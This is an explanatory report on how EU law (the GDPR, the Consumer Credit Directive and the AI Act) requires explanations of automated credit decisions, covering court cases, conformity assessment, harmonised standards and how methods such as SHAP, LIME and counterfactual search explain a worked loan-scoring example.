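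The Court also suggested that a national court could accept, as a sufficient explanation, information on how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. The Court did not require counterfactuals or say they would always be enough. It also did not rule out simple formulas, so the bank might satisfy the GDPR by sending the applicant 50 + 20 + 10 + 10 with a key to the terms, as long as it also told the applicant about the threshold.

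### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would endanger a business secret. The Court rejected this blanket exclusion. A controller that considers some of the information protected must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. A person who wants more than the controller offers must still start a proceeding and wait for a decision.

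Counterfactuals reduce the conflict, because the bank can tell the applicant that longer employment would have led to approval, without revealing the number of points or the extra term in the formula.

Article 86 of the AI Act does not mention trade secrets. A bank could still argue, under the article's second paragraph, that trade-secret law restricts the right. The courts would probably weigh such claims case by case here too, since a blanket exclusion would defeat this right as easily as the older one.

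### Which right covers a refused loan?

Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive is the most specific of the three rules. When a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess creditworthiness, consumers can request a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the processing, and its significance and effects on the decision. Member states had to apply the directive through national law from 20 November 2026.

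| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must explain | Controller | Lender | Deployer |
| Trigger | Significant decision made solely by automated means, including a score on which the decision strongly depends | Creditworthiness assessment involving automated processing of personal data | Significant and adverse decision based on an Annex III system |
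| Content | Logic, significance and expected consequences | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision | The system's role and the decision's main elements |
| Start | May 2018 | November 2026 | August 2026 on paper, December 2027 in practice |

Górski concludes that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring at all, because it gives way to other EU law and the Consumer Credit Directive already provides a right to an explanation. Wendehorst and Dorffner treat a bank's refusal to explain an AI-based credit assessment as a possible breach of Article 86. The directive does cover most of what the explanation would contain, but Górski's conclusion is too broad. Article 86 gives way only "to the extent" that another law provides the right. The directive covers the assessment of creditworthiness, while Article 86 covers the decision. If a bank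 refused someone with a good credit score because it had stopped lending in their region, Article 86 might still require the bank to say so, provided the decision was also based on the AI system's output. The directive also excludes mortgages and most loans above €100,000, so Article 86 could matter more for those.

### Two Bulgarian cases and a pending reform

The Sofia District Court has twice asked the Court of Justice to interpret Article 86. In *Yettel Bulgaria* (C-806/24), a telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills. According to Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, the customer argues that the company's automatic fee calculation falls under Article 86. The Official Journal of the EU's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) lists 17 questions. Several concern whether consumers may learn which algorithm and parameters produced an invoice. The Sofia court also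 asks whether it can demand the source code and "black box data", whether a judge must be able to review an automated decision, and whether a consumer who loses must pay legal costs if the company explained its algorithm only during the lawsuit.

The second case, *DZI* (C-245/25), is a dispute between two insurers in which a court expert prepared a report using software that generates automated results. MLex's *Bulgarian questions on 'high-risk AI' reach top EU court* (2026) describes what appears to be the same case, in which the software simulates a road accident from data that the expert enters. The Bulgarian court's ten questions include whether the expert's own check of the result satisfies the right to an explanation, or whether the expert must give a full account of the algorithm. EU Law Radar observes that requiring a full account would make proprietary software practically unusable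 in court, but that if no account were required, how much anyone may learn would depend on licence agreements.

The Court may never reach these questions. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, argues that neither case can yet succeed on Article 86 and that both have problems beyond timing. For example, Annex III does not list the billing of phone customers. It does list systems that help judicial authorities interpret facts and law, but an expert is not a judicial authority and does not decide the case. EU Law Radar listed *DZI* as pending in August 2026, and no ruling in either case appears to have been published by early December. Until one is, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* remains the best guide to how much of an algorithm a company must explain.

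The GDPR may change first. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending it in the same package as the AI Act changes, and White & Case reported after the Omnibus took effect that Parliament and Council were still negotiating the GDPR amendments. The security consultancy usd expects an agreement in the first half of 2027, according to its guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Commission's proposal would not change the wording of Article 15(1)(h), but it would let companies rely on the contract exception in Article 22 even where a human could have taken the decision. It would also let them refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person abuses the right for purposes other than data protection. A bank might invoke that rule against an applicant who wants an explanation in order to sue over being turned down.

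### The letter to the refused applicant

The letter below assumes that the applicant was refused in 2028, that a loan officer followed the score, and that all three laws apply as they now stand. The bank must provide some of the letter's information without being asked and the rest only on request, but it can send everything together.

| Sentence | Law that requires it | When |
|---|---|---|
| We have refused your application for a personal loan. | Consumer Credit Directive, Art. 18(9) | Unasked |
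| We used a high-risk AI system to assess your creditworthiness automatically. | AI Act, Art. 26(11); Consumer Credit Directive, Art. 18(9) | Unasked |
| The system gave you a score of 60, and a loan officer followed it. | Consumer Credit Directive, Art. 18(8); GDPR, Art. 15(1)(h) | On request |
| We approve loans only at a score of 70 or more, a limit we chose ourselves. | Consumer Credit Directive, Art. 18(8), as an effect on the decision; failing that, AI Act, Art. 86 | On request |
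| Two facts determined your score: you have been in your job for a year or less, which lowered it, and you have no arrears, which raised it. | GDPR, Art. 15(1)(h); Consumer Credit Directive, Art. 18(8) | On request |
| No other information about you affected the score. | The same two articles | On request |
| If you had held your job for more than a year, you would have scored 90 and we would have approved the loan. | None expressly, but it is one way to meet GDPR, Art. 15(1)(h) | On request |
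| One in five past borrowers with your score missed three payments within two years, but the score overstates the risk for people under 25. | Consumer Credit Directive, Art. 18(8), on the significance and risks of the processing | On request |
| You can ask a member of staff to reassess your application, give us your view and contest the refusal. | Consumer Credit Directive, Art. 18(8) and (9); GDPR, Art. 22(3) | Unasked |
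| You can complain to the data protection authority if you think we have withheld information. | GDPR, Art. 15(1)(f) | On request |

The AI Act adds little to this letter except the words "high-risk AI system". It would add more to a letter about a rejected job application or a refused public benefit, because no equivalent of the credit directive covers those decisions.

The sentence about longer employment needs the most care. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a 32-year-old whom a bank turns down and advises to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She may plan to save for two years, assuming that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough and that being two years older makes no difference. With a complex model, either assumption can be false, and she has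 no way of knowing whether it is. The paper proposes that whoever supplies the explanation should state these limits beside it. In the small loan model the advice is unusually robust, since someone with more than a year in the job reaches 70 even with arrears. But the firm could retrain the model, or the bank could raise its threshold, before the applicant returns. The letter's account of what would have happened to this application is therefore no guarantee that a later one will succeed.

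The sentence "No other information about you affected the score" may help the applicant most, because it shows that the score used neither income nor expenses. Article 18(3) of the directive requires lenders to base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other economic circumstances. Unless the bank checked income and expenses separately, the applicant can argue that the assessment was unlawful, whatever the score.

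## Who decides whether the documentation and explanations are good enough?

For credit scoring and most other Annex III uses, the provider first decides whether its own documentation and explanations are good enough, and no outside body has to check its work before the system is sold. Authorities can later demand the documentation, order corrections and impose fines. The standard meant to give providers and authorities a common measure of transparency is still unfinished, and it will not cover the explanation that a bank owes a credit applicant.

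### The loan model's conformity assessment

Before the software firm sells its model in 2028, it must carry out the conformity assessment in Article 43. For credit scoring, the assessment follows a procedure called internal control, which Annex VI sets out in three steps. The firm first checks that its quality management system, meaning its written procedures for designing, testing and documenting products, complies with Article 17. It then examines the technical file to judge whether the model meets the Act's requirements, including that the bank be able to interpret a score. Finally, it checks that its development process and monitoring plans match the file.

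If the firm is satisfied, it signs an EU declaration of conformity and takes legal responsibility for the result. It must repeat the assessment if it later makes a substantial modification, such as an unplanned change that affects compliance. Adding the applicant's income as a third input could well count as one.

The people who wrote the instructions for use may therefore also judge whether a loan officer can understand them. Neither Article 13 nor Annex VI expressly requires the firm to test the instructions on a loan officer first.

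### When an outside body checks

According to the preamble to the Omnibus, biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems for which a notified body may have to carry out the assessment. The provider of an emotion recognition system, for example, can choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications (technical rules the Commission can adopt when standards are missing or inadequate). Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system.

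For products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, the product law sets the assessment procedure. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can still do this, but only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A system that falls under both Annex I and Annex III follows the product law's procedure.

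A notified body can see much more than a deployer. It has access to the training and test data, can demand further tests, and can examine the trained model if the data and tests are not enough. It could therefore check whether the explanations a system displays match the model's behaviour. Nobody outside the firm has to make this check for the loan model before it is sold.

### Who can demand the file after sale

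Market surveillance authorities can require the firm to hand over its documentation and data sets. They can demand the source code only if they need it to assess conformity and other checks have proved insufficient. Under Article 74, the national financial supervisor is normally the market surveillance authority for a bank's use of AI in its financial services. The software firm is not a financial institution, so a different authority may supervise it, and a dispute over one loan refusal could involve both authorities.

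Bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as national equality bodies, can also obtain the documentation if they need it for their work. Since the Omnibus, they request it from the market surveillance authority, which must get it from the provider or deployer where necessary. A 23-year-old applicant who suspects age discrimination has no right under the Act to see the technical file, but an equality body investigating the case could look there for the firm's test results for borrowers under 25.

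The Commission's AI Office supervises some AI systems in place of national authorities, including many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems that form part of very large online platforms. The Omnibus allows the Office to order companies to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems". If a company gives incomplete answers during a formally ordered inspection, the Office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. These explanations go to the Office, and people affected by the systems have no right to receive them.

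### Corrections and fines

If the technical file is missing, the authority must order the provider to put that right. If a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights and breaches the Act, the authority can require the company to correct it, withdraw it from the market or recall it, usually within 15 working days. The authority can also require measures against a dangerous system that complies with the Act, so passing a conformity assessment does not fully protect a provider.

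Providers that breach their documentation and transparency duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, the same limit that applies to deployers. Giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, as Osborne Clarke's copy of Article 99 shows. The higher of the two figures is the limit for large companies, and the lower is the limit for small and medium-sized enterprises and, since the Omnibus, small mid-caps.

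If the software firm is a small company with a turnover of €4 million, it could be fined up to €120,000 for inadequate instructions and up to €40,000 for misleading the authority. A bank with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million for using the system contrary to those instructions. The Omnibus also added fines for suppliers and original developers that fail to give a provider the help Article 25 requires. Article 99 sets no fine for a bank that skips its fundamental rights impact assessment, so member states must set their own penalty.

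### What a harmonised standard changes

An authority reviewing the firm's file has to decide what "sufficiently transparent" means for a credit score. If the firm had followed a harmonised standard on transparency cited in the Official Journal, the authority would have to presume that the firm met the parts of Article 13 that the standard covered. The authority could still rebut that presumption, for instance with evidence that loan officers regularly misread the scores. Following a standard is voluntary, but a firm that doesn't follow one has to show for itself that it meets all of Article 13.

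Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards at the Commission's request through a joint committee called JTC 21. National standards bodies comment and vote on each draft in a public enquiry, and normally vote again on the final text. The Commission then reviews the substance of the published standard before citing it, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The four standards closest to the duties on documentation and explanation have reached these stages:

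| Standard | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management | Published in July 2026, cited on 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Submitted to public enquiry on 28 May 2026, publication planned for May 2027 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Under development |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Public enquiry closed on 7 October 2026 |

The prefix "prEN" marks a draft. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, recorded its citation. The logging dates come from *AI trustworthiness framework*, a listing in iTeh Standards' online shop that includes a preview of the draft. The oversight dates come from a notice by DIN, the German standards body, also titled *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists the transparency standard as under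 development but gives no enquiry date.

EN 18286 took about a year to go from enquiry draft to the Official Journal, even though it failed its first vote. At that pace, the enquiry on the transparency standard would have to open by about December 2026 for the Commission to cite the standard before the high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027. Until the Commission cites it, providers have no harmonised standard to rely on for Article 13.

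The effect of EN 18286 is less certain than its citation suggests. In its 2025 request for standards, the European Commission described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, but the duty to have a quality management system is in Article 17. The Omnibus refers to a presumption for both sets of duties, which suggests that lawmakers expect it to cover Article 17 too.

Documents from before mid-2026 use different numbers for the drafts. In February, the European trade union confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2026) still listed logging, transparency and human oversight together as 18229-1, and accuracy and robustness as 18229-2. In March, Serbia's standards institute registered a third part on transparency and human oversight (ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework*), and the committee later separated those two subjects. A 2025 article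 that cites prEN 18229-2 therefore probably means the draft on accuracy and robustness.

### What the drafts cover

DIN has published the contents list of prEN 18229-3 but not the clauses. According to DIN, the draft groups oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It has separate clauses on functions that let a person disregard, override or reverse an output. In the loan case, an officer might ignore the score of 60, approve the loan despite it, or undo a refusal the bank has already issued.

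Two headings bear directly on explanation. "Output interpretation support for designated persons" is followed by a clause on training material for the same people. "Testing for automation bias" concerns people's tendency to rely too much on automated output. If the final standard keeps a testing requirement, providers will have to examine how people respond to a system as well as what it displays on screen. The headings contain no threshold for what is good enough. The clauses on automation bias and interpretation support all begin on page 21 of a document of about 29 pages, so they must be short.

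The preview of the logging draft shows that it defines traceability for Article 12 as being able to reconstruct from the logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account is sufficient if an authority or the provider can verify that the system was working like the version on the market and within its intended purpose. The software firm could meet that test with a log showing that the approved version calculated 60 correctly, even if nobody had told the applicant why. The draft also links how long logs must be kept to the kind of harm. If the harm is irreversible, the provider must keep them long enough for someone to identify it and trace its cause, which could be much longer than the Act's minimum of six months.

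EN 18286 deals with the provider's organisation. The contents list of its October 2025 draft, in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*, includes a compliance strategy, testing, product documentation and changes to systems, with an annex on consulting people about fundamental rights. A firm could use it to ensure someone reviews the instructions and updates them with each version of the model. The transparency standard deals with whether a loan officer can understand those instructions.

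### A list of what to disclose

One standard on transparency already exists, the international standard EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025. CEN approved it in August 2025 and published it that November. According to the preview in iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2025), it is a taxonomy of the information that an organisation might disclose about an AI system. The taxonomy has four levels: the system's social and environmental context, the system as a whole, the models inside it, and the data sets.

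The software firm could use the standard as a checklist. Under the system's functional limitations, it would record that the score overstates the risk for applicants under 25. At the model level, it would list the two facts the model uses and describe the formula. Under data provenance, it would name the three banks that supplied the loan records. The standard also gives the firm, the bank and an auditor the same names for these items.

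The taxonomy sets no threshold for a good explanation. Under clause 5.3, an organisation can weigh the costs and benefits of each disclosure and "define the appropriate level of transparency needed for its specific use case", so two firms could use the taxonomy properly and disclose very different amounts. In the briefing *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, scientists at the Commission's Joint Research Centre suggested using the taxonomy as a foundation for a harmonised standard that would add requirements. They warned that documents containing only guidance and recommendations cannot give a presumption of conformity.

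The briefing says those added requirements should make information "comprehensive, meaningful, accessible and understandable for its intended audience". This wording is close to Article 13's and does not specify how a provider would show that its audience had understood. The briefing is more concrete about human oversight, where it says standards are expected to define criteria for testing whether the measures work, with human participants where necessary.

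### The Commission's guidelines

The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems are of little help here. According to *EU AI Act* (2026), a June note by the law firm Arthur Cox, they deal with whether a system is high-risk, and discuss human oversight as a factor in that classification.

A separate set of guidelines must cover the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 and the duties in Articles 25 and 26. The Omnibus sets no deadline for these guidelines, although it sets one of 1 August 2027 for guidance on combining the Act with product law. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published guidelines on what counts as an adequate explanation.

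Neither the list of articles for these guidelines nor the Commission's request for standards includes Article 86. The bank will therefore have no standard for what it tells the applicant, although the provider may eventually have one for what it tells the bank. If the bank and the applicant disagree about whether the letter explains enough, the courts will have to decide.

### Should standards bodies make these judgments?

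The European Commission defended the system in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions. Since 1985, EU product laws have set essential requirements and left the technical details to standards. The Commission requests each standard, monitors the drafting and reviews the result, and Parliament or a member state can object after it is cited. This division suits some of the work, such as designing a sound test for automation bias, which takes expertise in experiments. A committee can also revise the method without waiting for Parliament and Council to amend a law.

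The complaint came from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU. It argues that harmonised standards are part of EU law, as the Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016), and should therefore be written under the same principles of openness as other EU law. This concern is especially relevant to explanation, because how much a loan officer must understand before refusing someone is partly a question about that person's rights, on which engineers have no special authority. The Joint Research Centre has also observed that existing international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations, whereas the Act protects individuals.

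The Commission cites its AI Office and the Joint Research Centre as its sources of expertise. About a dozen of their officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, and seven Commission officials observe the committee's work. But the Commission also says that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard meets the law's requirements. For explanations, technical content is hard to separate from legal requirements, because the choice of a test for understanding also determines how much understanding the law will demand in practice.

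Corporate Europe Observatory also says that a few large companies dominate the work. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the committee doesn't publish its minutes or its members' affiliations, and the Commission told the Observatory that it had no documents showing those affiliations. The committee has a task group on inclusiveness, and CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on how they involve small firms and civil society. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* notes that the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

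The failed vote on that standard is better evidence that drafts face real scrutiny, since national bodies can evidently send a draft back. ETUC reports that in the enquiry that closed in January 2026, too few national members voted for the draft, those in favour represented too small a share of the population, and the draft drew 1,288 comments. We cannot judge how much influence consumer groups or trade unions have over the revised text without knowing who wrote it.

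Access to the texts costs money. The German edition of EN 18286 starts at €149.80 (DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026)), and DIN charges at least €90.50 for the draft on logging and €105.20 for the draft on human oversight. A software firm can easily afford these prices, but they are an obstacle for a refused applicant who wants to know what the firm should have done. The charge can sometimes be avoided. Greece's standards body put the text of the draft quality management standard online (CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025)), and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards.

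That ruling did not settle whether the public may also see agendas, minutes and lists of participants. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman acknowledged in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the Commission had clarified its own role, but found that important issues about openness remained. The Ombudsman asked for a meeting by mid-June to discuss whether the Commission has the legal means to make the standards bodies disclose more while they are still drafting.

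## What do the main explainability methods compute?

Most explainability methods run a trained model on many inputs and summarise how its output changes. They differ in which inputs they try and what they compare the results with, so they can give different explanations for the same loan refusal without any of them being wrong.

### Readable models and post-hoc methods

People can read short decision trees and small sets of rules directly, just as they can read the loan formula. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of an online textbook on machine learning, calls such models interpretable by design. It contrasts them with post-hoc methods, which analysts apply after training. Many post-hoc methods are model-agnostic, meaning they need only the model's inputs and outputs. Others use the internal workings of one kind of model, such as the layers of a neural network.

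A local explanation explains one case, such as the applicant's score of 60. A global explanation explains the model's behaviour across many cases, such as how it scores people in new jobs.

The loan formula doesn't need post-hoc methods, but it is useful for studying them because anyone can check the results by hand. Where a method needs data on a group of people, the calculations below use the 10,800 test loans from the firm's technical file. Of these borrowers, 900 scored 50, 1,500 scored 60, 1,800 scored 70 and 6,600 scored 90.

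### Shapley values (SHAP)

SHAP is a feature attribution method, so it gives each input a share of the model's output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases it on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work among the people who did it. SHAP replaces the people with inputs and divides the difference between the applicant's score and the score of a reference case.

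The calculation starts from a reference applicant. Change the inputs one at a time to the real applicant's values, and note how far the score moves at each step. The order can affect the size of the steps, so repeat this for every possible order and average the steps for each input. As a formula, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The value v(S) is the change in the score after switching only the inputs in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i, and the second is what switching i adds once the inputs in S have switched.

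A reference applicant with a new job and arrears scores 50. The real applicant also has a new job, so switching that input changes nothing and its share is 0. Switching from arrears to the real applicant's clean record raises the score to 60, so the record's share is +10.

If the reference applicant has both advantages, the reference score is 90. Switching to a new job lowers the score to 60, so the job's share is −30. Both applicants have a clean record, so the record's share is 0.

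The order matters only when the reference applicant differs in both facts, for example by having a longer job and arrears. That applicant scores 70. Switching the job first lowers the score by 20 points, to 50, and switching to the clean record then adds 10. Switching the record first adds 20, and switching the job then subtracts 30. The average changes are −25 for the job and +15 for the record.

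| Reference case | Its score | Share of the new job | Share of the clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| New job, arrears | 50 | 0 | +10 |
| Job held over a year, arrears | 70 | −25 | +15 |
| Job held over a year, no arrears | 90 | −30 | 0 |
| Average over all 10,800 borrowers | 79.2 | −22.5 | +3.3 |
| Average over the 8,400 borrowers scoring 70 or more | 85.7 | −28.9 | +3.2 |

In every row, the reference score and the two shares add up to 60. The last two rows use a group as the reference, as SHAP software normally does. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) proves that if absent inputs take their values from members of the group, each input's share is the average of the shares computed with each member as the reference.

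*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes ordinary SHAP values as explaining why the model gave this output rather than its average output. It adds that there may be no case with the average output, which is true here because no applicant can score 79.2.

Merrick and Taly found that the reference also matters in a model trained on data from the lending platform Lending Club. The model gave a borrower with a high income a default score of 0.28, high enough for rejection. Credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received a share of 0.00 when the borrower was compared with all applicants, but 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 when the borrower was compared with accepted applicants only. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest share both times, but someone who saw only the first result would conclude that income and credit score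 had not affected the score.

### What SHAP assumes

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the output has three desirable properties. The shares must add up to the output (local accuracy), an absent input must get no share (missingness), and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input counts for more (consistency). The proof applies only after someone has decided what it means for an input to be absent, so it does not show that SHAP gives the one right answer, as people sometimes assume. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that methods make this decision differently, so the same prediction has many Shapley values.

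One option, used for the table above, is to fill in absent inputs without regard to the values of the others. When inputs are related, this can create people who don't exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. Lundberg and Lee's definition instead averages over people who have the same values for the present inputs, although they often approximate this by treating the inputs as independent. For the loan applicant, their definition gives −23.7 for the job and +4.5 for the record, because borrowers with new jobs more often have arrears.

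Averaging over similar people can hide which inputs a model uses. Merrick and Taly give the example of a hiring model that recommends every man and ignores lifting ability. In their data, all good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, SHAP in its original definition gives sex and lifting 0.05 each, even though the model uses only sex. Filling in the inputs independently gives sex 0.10 and lifting 0, which is the result anyone investigating discrimination would need.

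Shapley values also don't generally show what would happen if an input changed. Günther and colleagues explain that reading them this way is reliable only for additive models, in which each input has its own separate effect. The loan model is not additive, because its last term rewards the combination of a longer job and a clean record. The applicant would therefore gain 30 points by staying in the job, even though the table shows −22.5.

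Calculating exact values requires the model's output for every combination of present and absent inputs. Two inputs have four combinations, and 20 have more than a million. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider exact values generally infeasible beyond 20 inputs. For models made of decision trees, TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to avoid trying every combination. Other versions estimate the values from a sample of combinations.

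### Local surrogate models (LIME)

LIME explains a complicated model by fitting a simple one to its behaviour near a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it to explain any classifier without access to its internal workings. The program makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. It then looks for the simple model g that minimises

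Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here f is the original model, x is the case and z is an altered copy of x. D is the distance between x and z, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The term Ω penalises complicated explanations, for instance by limiting how many inputs g may use.

The loan model has only four possible cases, so there is no need to sample. Suppose the applicant's own case has a weight of 1, the weight falls to a quarter with one fact changed, and it falls to a sixteenth with both changed. The best-fitting linear formula is then

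score ≈ 48.4 + 28 (job held over a year) + 12 (no arrears)

This gives the applicant 60.4 points, slightly more than the real score. If all four cases have equal weight, the formula becomes 47.5 + 25 + 15, and the applicant gets 62.5. As more of the weight goes to the applicant's own case, the two effects approach 30 and 10, the exact results of changing one fact at a time. No theorem determines the right width for the neighbourhood, so whoever runs LIME has to choose it.

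LIME relies on a simple model, usually a linear one, to approximate the original model well enough near the case being explained. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful explanation may not exist if the original model is highly non-linear even close to that case. They suggest measuring the fit and reporting it with the explanation. The altered copies must also vary the features the model responds to. For example, graying out parts of a photograph cannot explain why a model classifies sepia-toned pictures as retro.

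Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's calculation returns Shapley values if the penalty is zero and a copy that keeps k of the case's n inputs has the weight (n − 1) / [C(n, k) k (n − k)], where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of n inputs. Kernel SHAP, a common version of SHAP, uses LIME's calculation with these settings.

### Counterfactual search

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposed explaining decisions covered by the GDPR through counterfactuals, the changes in the inputs that would have changed the result, partly because people can use them without understanding the model. To find one, a program searches for an altered case x′ that minimises

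λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term measures how far the model's output for the altered case is from the target output y′, and the second measures how far the altered case is from the real one. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to the target.

The approved case nearest to the refused applicant's has the same clean record but a job held for more than a year. The bank can therefore state in its letter that more time in the job would have raised the applicant's score from 60 to 90.

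The formula returns that answer only if the firm sets the target carefully. Suppose the firm enters 70, the lowest score that leads to approval. The case with a longer job overshoots that target by 20 points. A case with a longer job and arrears scores exactly 70, so the program would eventually select it instead, and the applicant would be advised to keep the job and miss some payments. The firm avoids this by making approval the target instead of a specific score.

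The method also requires choosing how to measure the distance between inputs. The 2017 paper recommends dividing the change in each input by its median absolute deviation, which measures how much the input typically varies, and adding up the results. This favours explanations that change only a few inputs. This measure fails for the loan model because most borrowers have a longer job and most have no arrears, so both median absolute deviations are zero and the program can't divide by them. Counting the changed facts works better here.

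The paper shows how the choice of distance measure affects the result, using a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance test and race. For a student with an earlier grade average of 3.1 and a test score of 39, the network predicted slightly above-average results. The search looked for the nearest case with an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, it lowered the grade average to 1.5 and barely changed the test score. With the recommended distance, it kept the grade average at 3.1 and lowered the test score to 34.

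For the two black students in the sample, the search also changed race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. The paper warns that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one way of changing the result.

Counterfactual search usually assumes that each input can change while the others stay the same. The 2017 paper defends this assumption by arguing that people can use the result to check their data for errors, and an error in one entry needn't affect the others. The defence is weaker when the bank offers the counterfactual as advice, because changing one circumstance often changes others.

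### Partial dependence

Partial dependence is a global method that shows how a model's average output varies with one input. To calculate it for longer employment, give all 10,800 borrowers a job held over a year, leave their payment records alone and average the scores. Then give them all a new job and average again. In general,

PD(a) = (1/m) Σ f(a, cᵢ)

where a is the value given to everyone, m is the number of people and cᵢ stands for the other inputs of person i.

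Three quarters of the borrowers have no arrears. With a longer job, the average is 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 70 = 85. With a new job, it is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 50 = 57.5. The difference of 27.5 points is correct as an average, but the difference is 20 points for borrowers with arrears and 30 for those without.

*Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, another chapter of the online textbook, notes that because the plot shows an average, it can be flat when an input raises the output for half the people and lowers it for the rest. Drawing a separate line for each person, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, reveals such differences.

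Partial dependence also assumes that the input being examined does not vary with the others. In the textbook's example, a model predicts walking speed from height and weight. To find the average prediction for a height of two metres, the method gives that height to everyone in the data, including people who weigh less than 50 kilograms. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) recommends accumulated local effects for related inputs. This method measures how the output changes over small steps in the input, using only people whose real values lie near each step, and then adds up the changes.

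### Surrogate trees and rules

A global surrogate is a readable model that imitates an unreadable one. The procedure in the Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models* is to train the original model, use it to make predictions for a new data set, and train a decision tree or other readable model to reproduce those predictions. Because the surrogate isn't trained on the real outcomes, it describes the original model and shouldn't be read as a description of how borrowers behave.

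A tree with a single split, fitted to the scores of the 10,800 borrowers, would divide them by length of employment. It would predict 56.3 for people in new jobs and 85.7 for everyone else, and account for 72% of the variation in scores. A second level of splits would reproduce all four scores exactly. A tree that closely matched a model with hundreds of inputs could be too large to read, so the analyst has to give up some accuracy for readability.

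The result is different if the surrogate imitates the bank's decisions. At a threshold of 70, the rule "approve the loan if the applicant has held the same job for more than a year" reproduces every decision. Payment history affects the score but does not change any decision. If the bank lowered its threshold to 60, the rule would become "refuse only people with both a new job and arrears", even though the firm's model had not changed.

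A method called Anchors finds rules for single cases. As Sarpong and Commey describe it, when the rule holds, the model must give the same result with high probability, whatever the other inputs are. For the refused applicant, "job held for a year or less" is such a rule, because the model refuses every applicant who meets it. The probability depends on which other cases the program tries, so someone has to define the neighbourhood, as with LIME.

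### Someone has to choose the question

| Question | Method | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why 60 and not the 50 of someone with neither advantage? | Shapley values | Clean record +10, new job 0 |
| Why 60 and not the 90 of someone with both advantages? | Shapley values | New job −30, clean record 0 |
| Which simple formula fits the scores of similar applicants? | LIME | 48.4 + 28 + 12, with the weights chosen above |
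| What is the smallest change that would have led to approval? | Counterfactual search | A job held over a year |
| How much does a longer job add on average? | Partial dependence | 27.5 points |
| Which rule reproduces the bank's decisions? | Surrogate rule | Approve if the job has lasted over a year |

Every answer in the table is correct, but some are more useful to the applicant than others. A bank that wanted to avoid an argument could report only the first, which compares the applicant with someone in a new job with arrears. The applicant would learn that a clean record had added 10 points and a new job had taken none away, but not why the bank refused the application. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal the omission.

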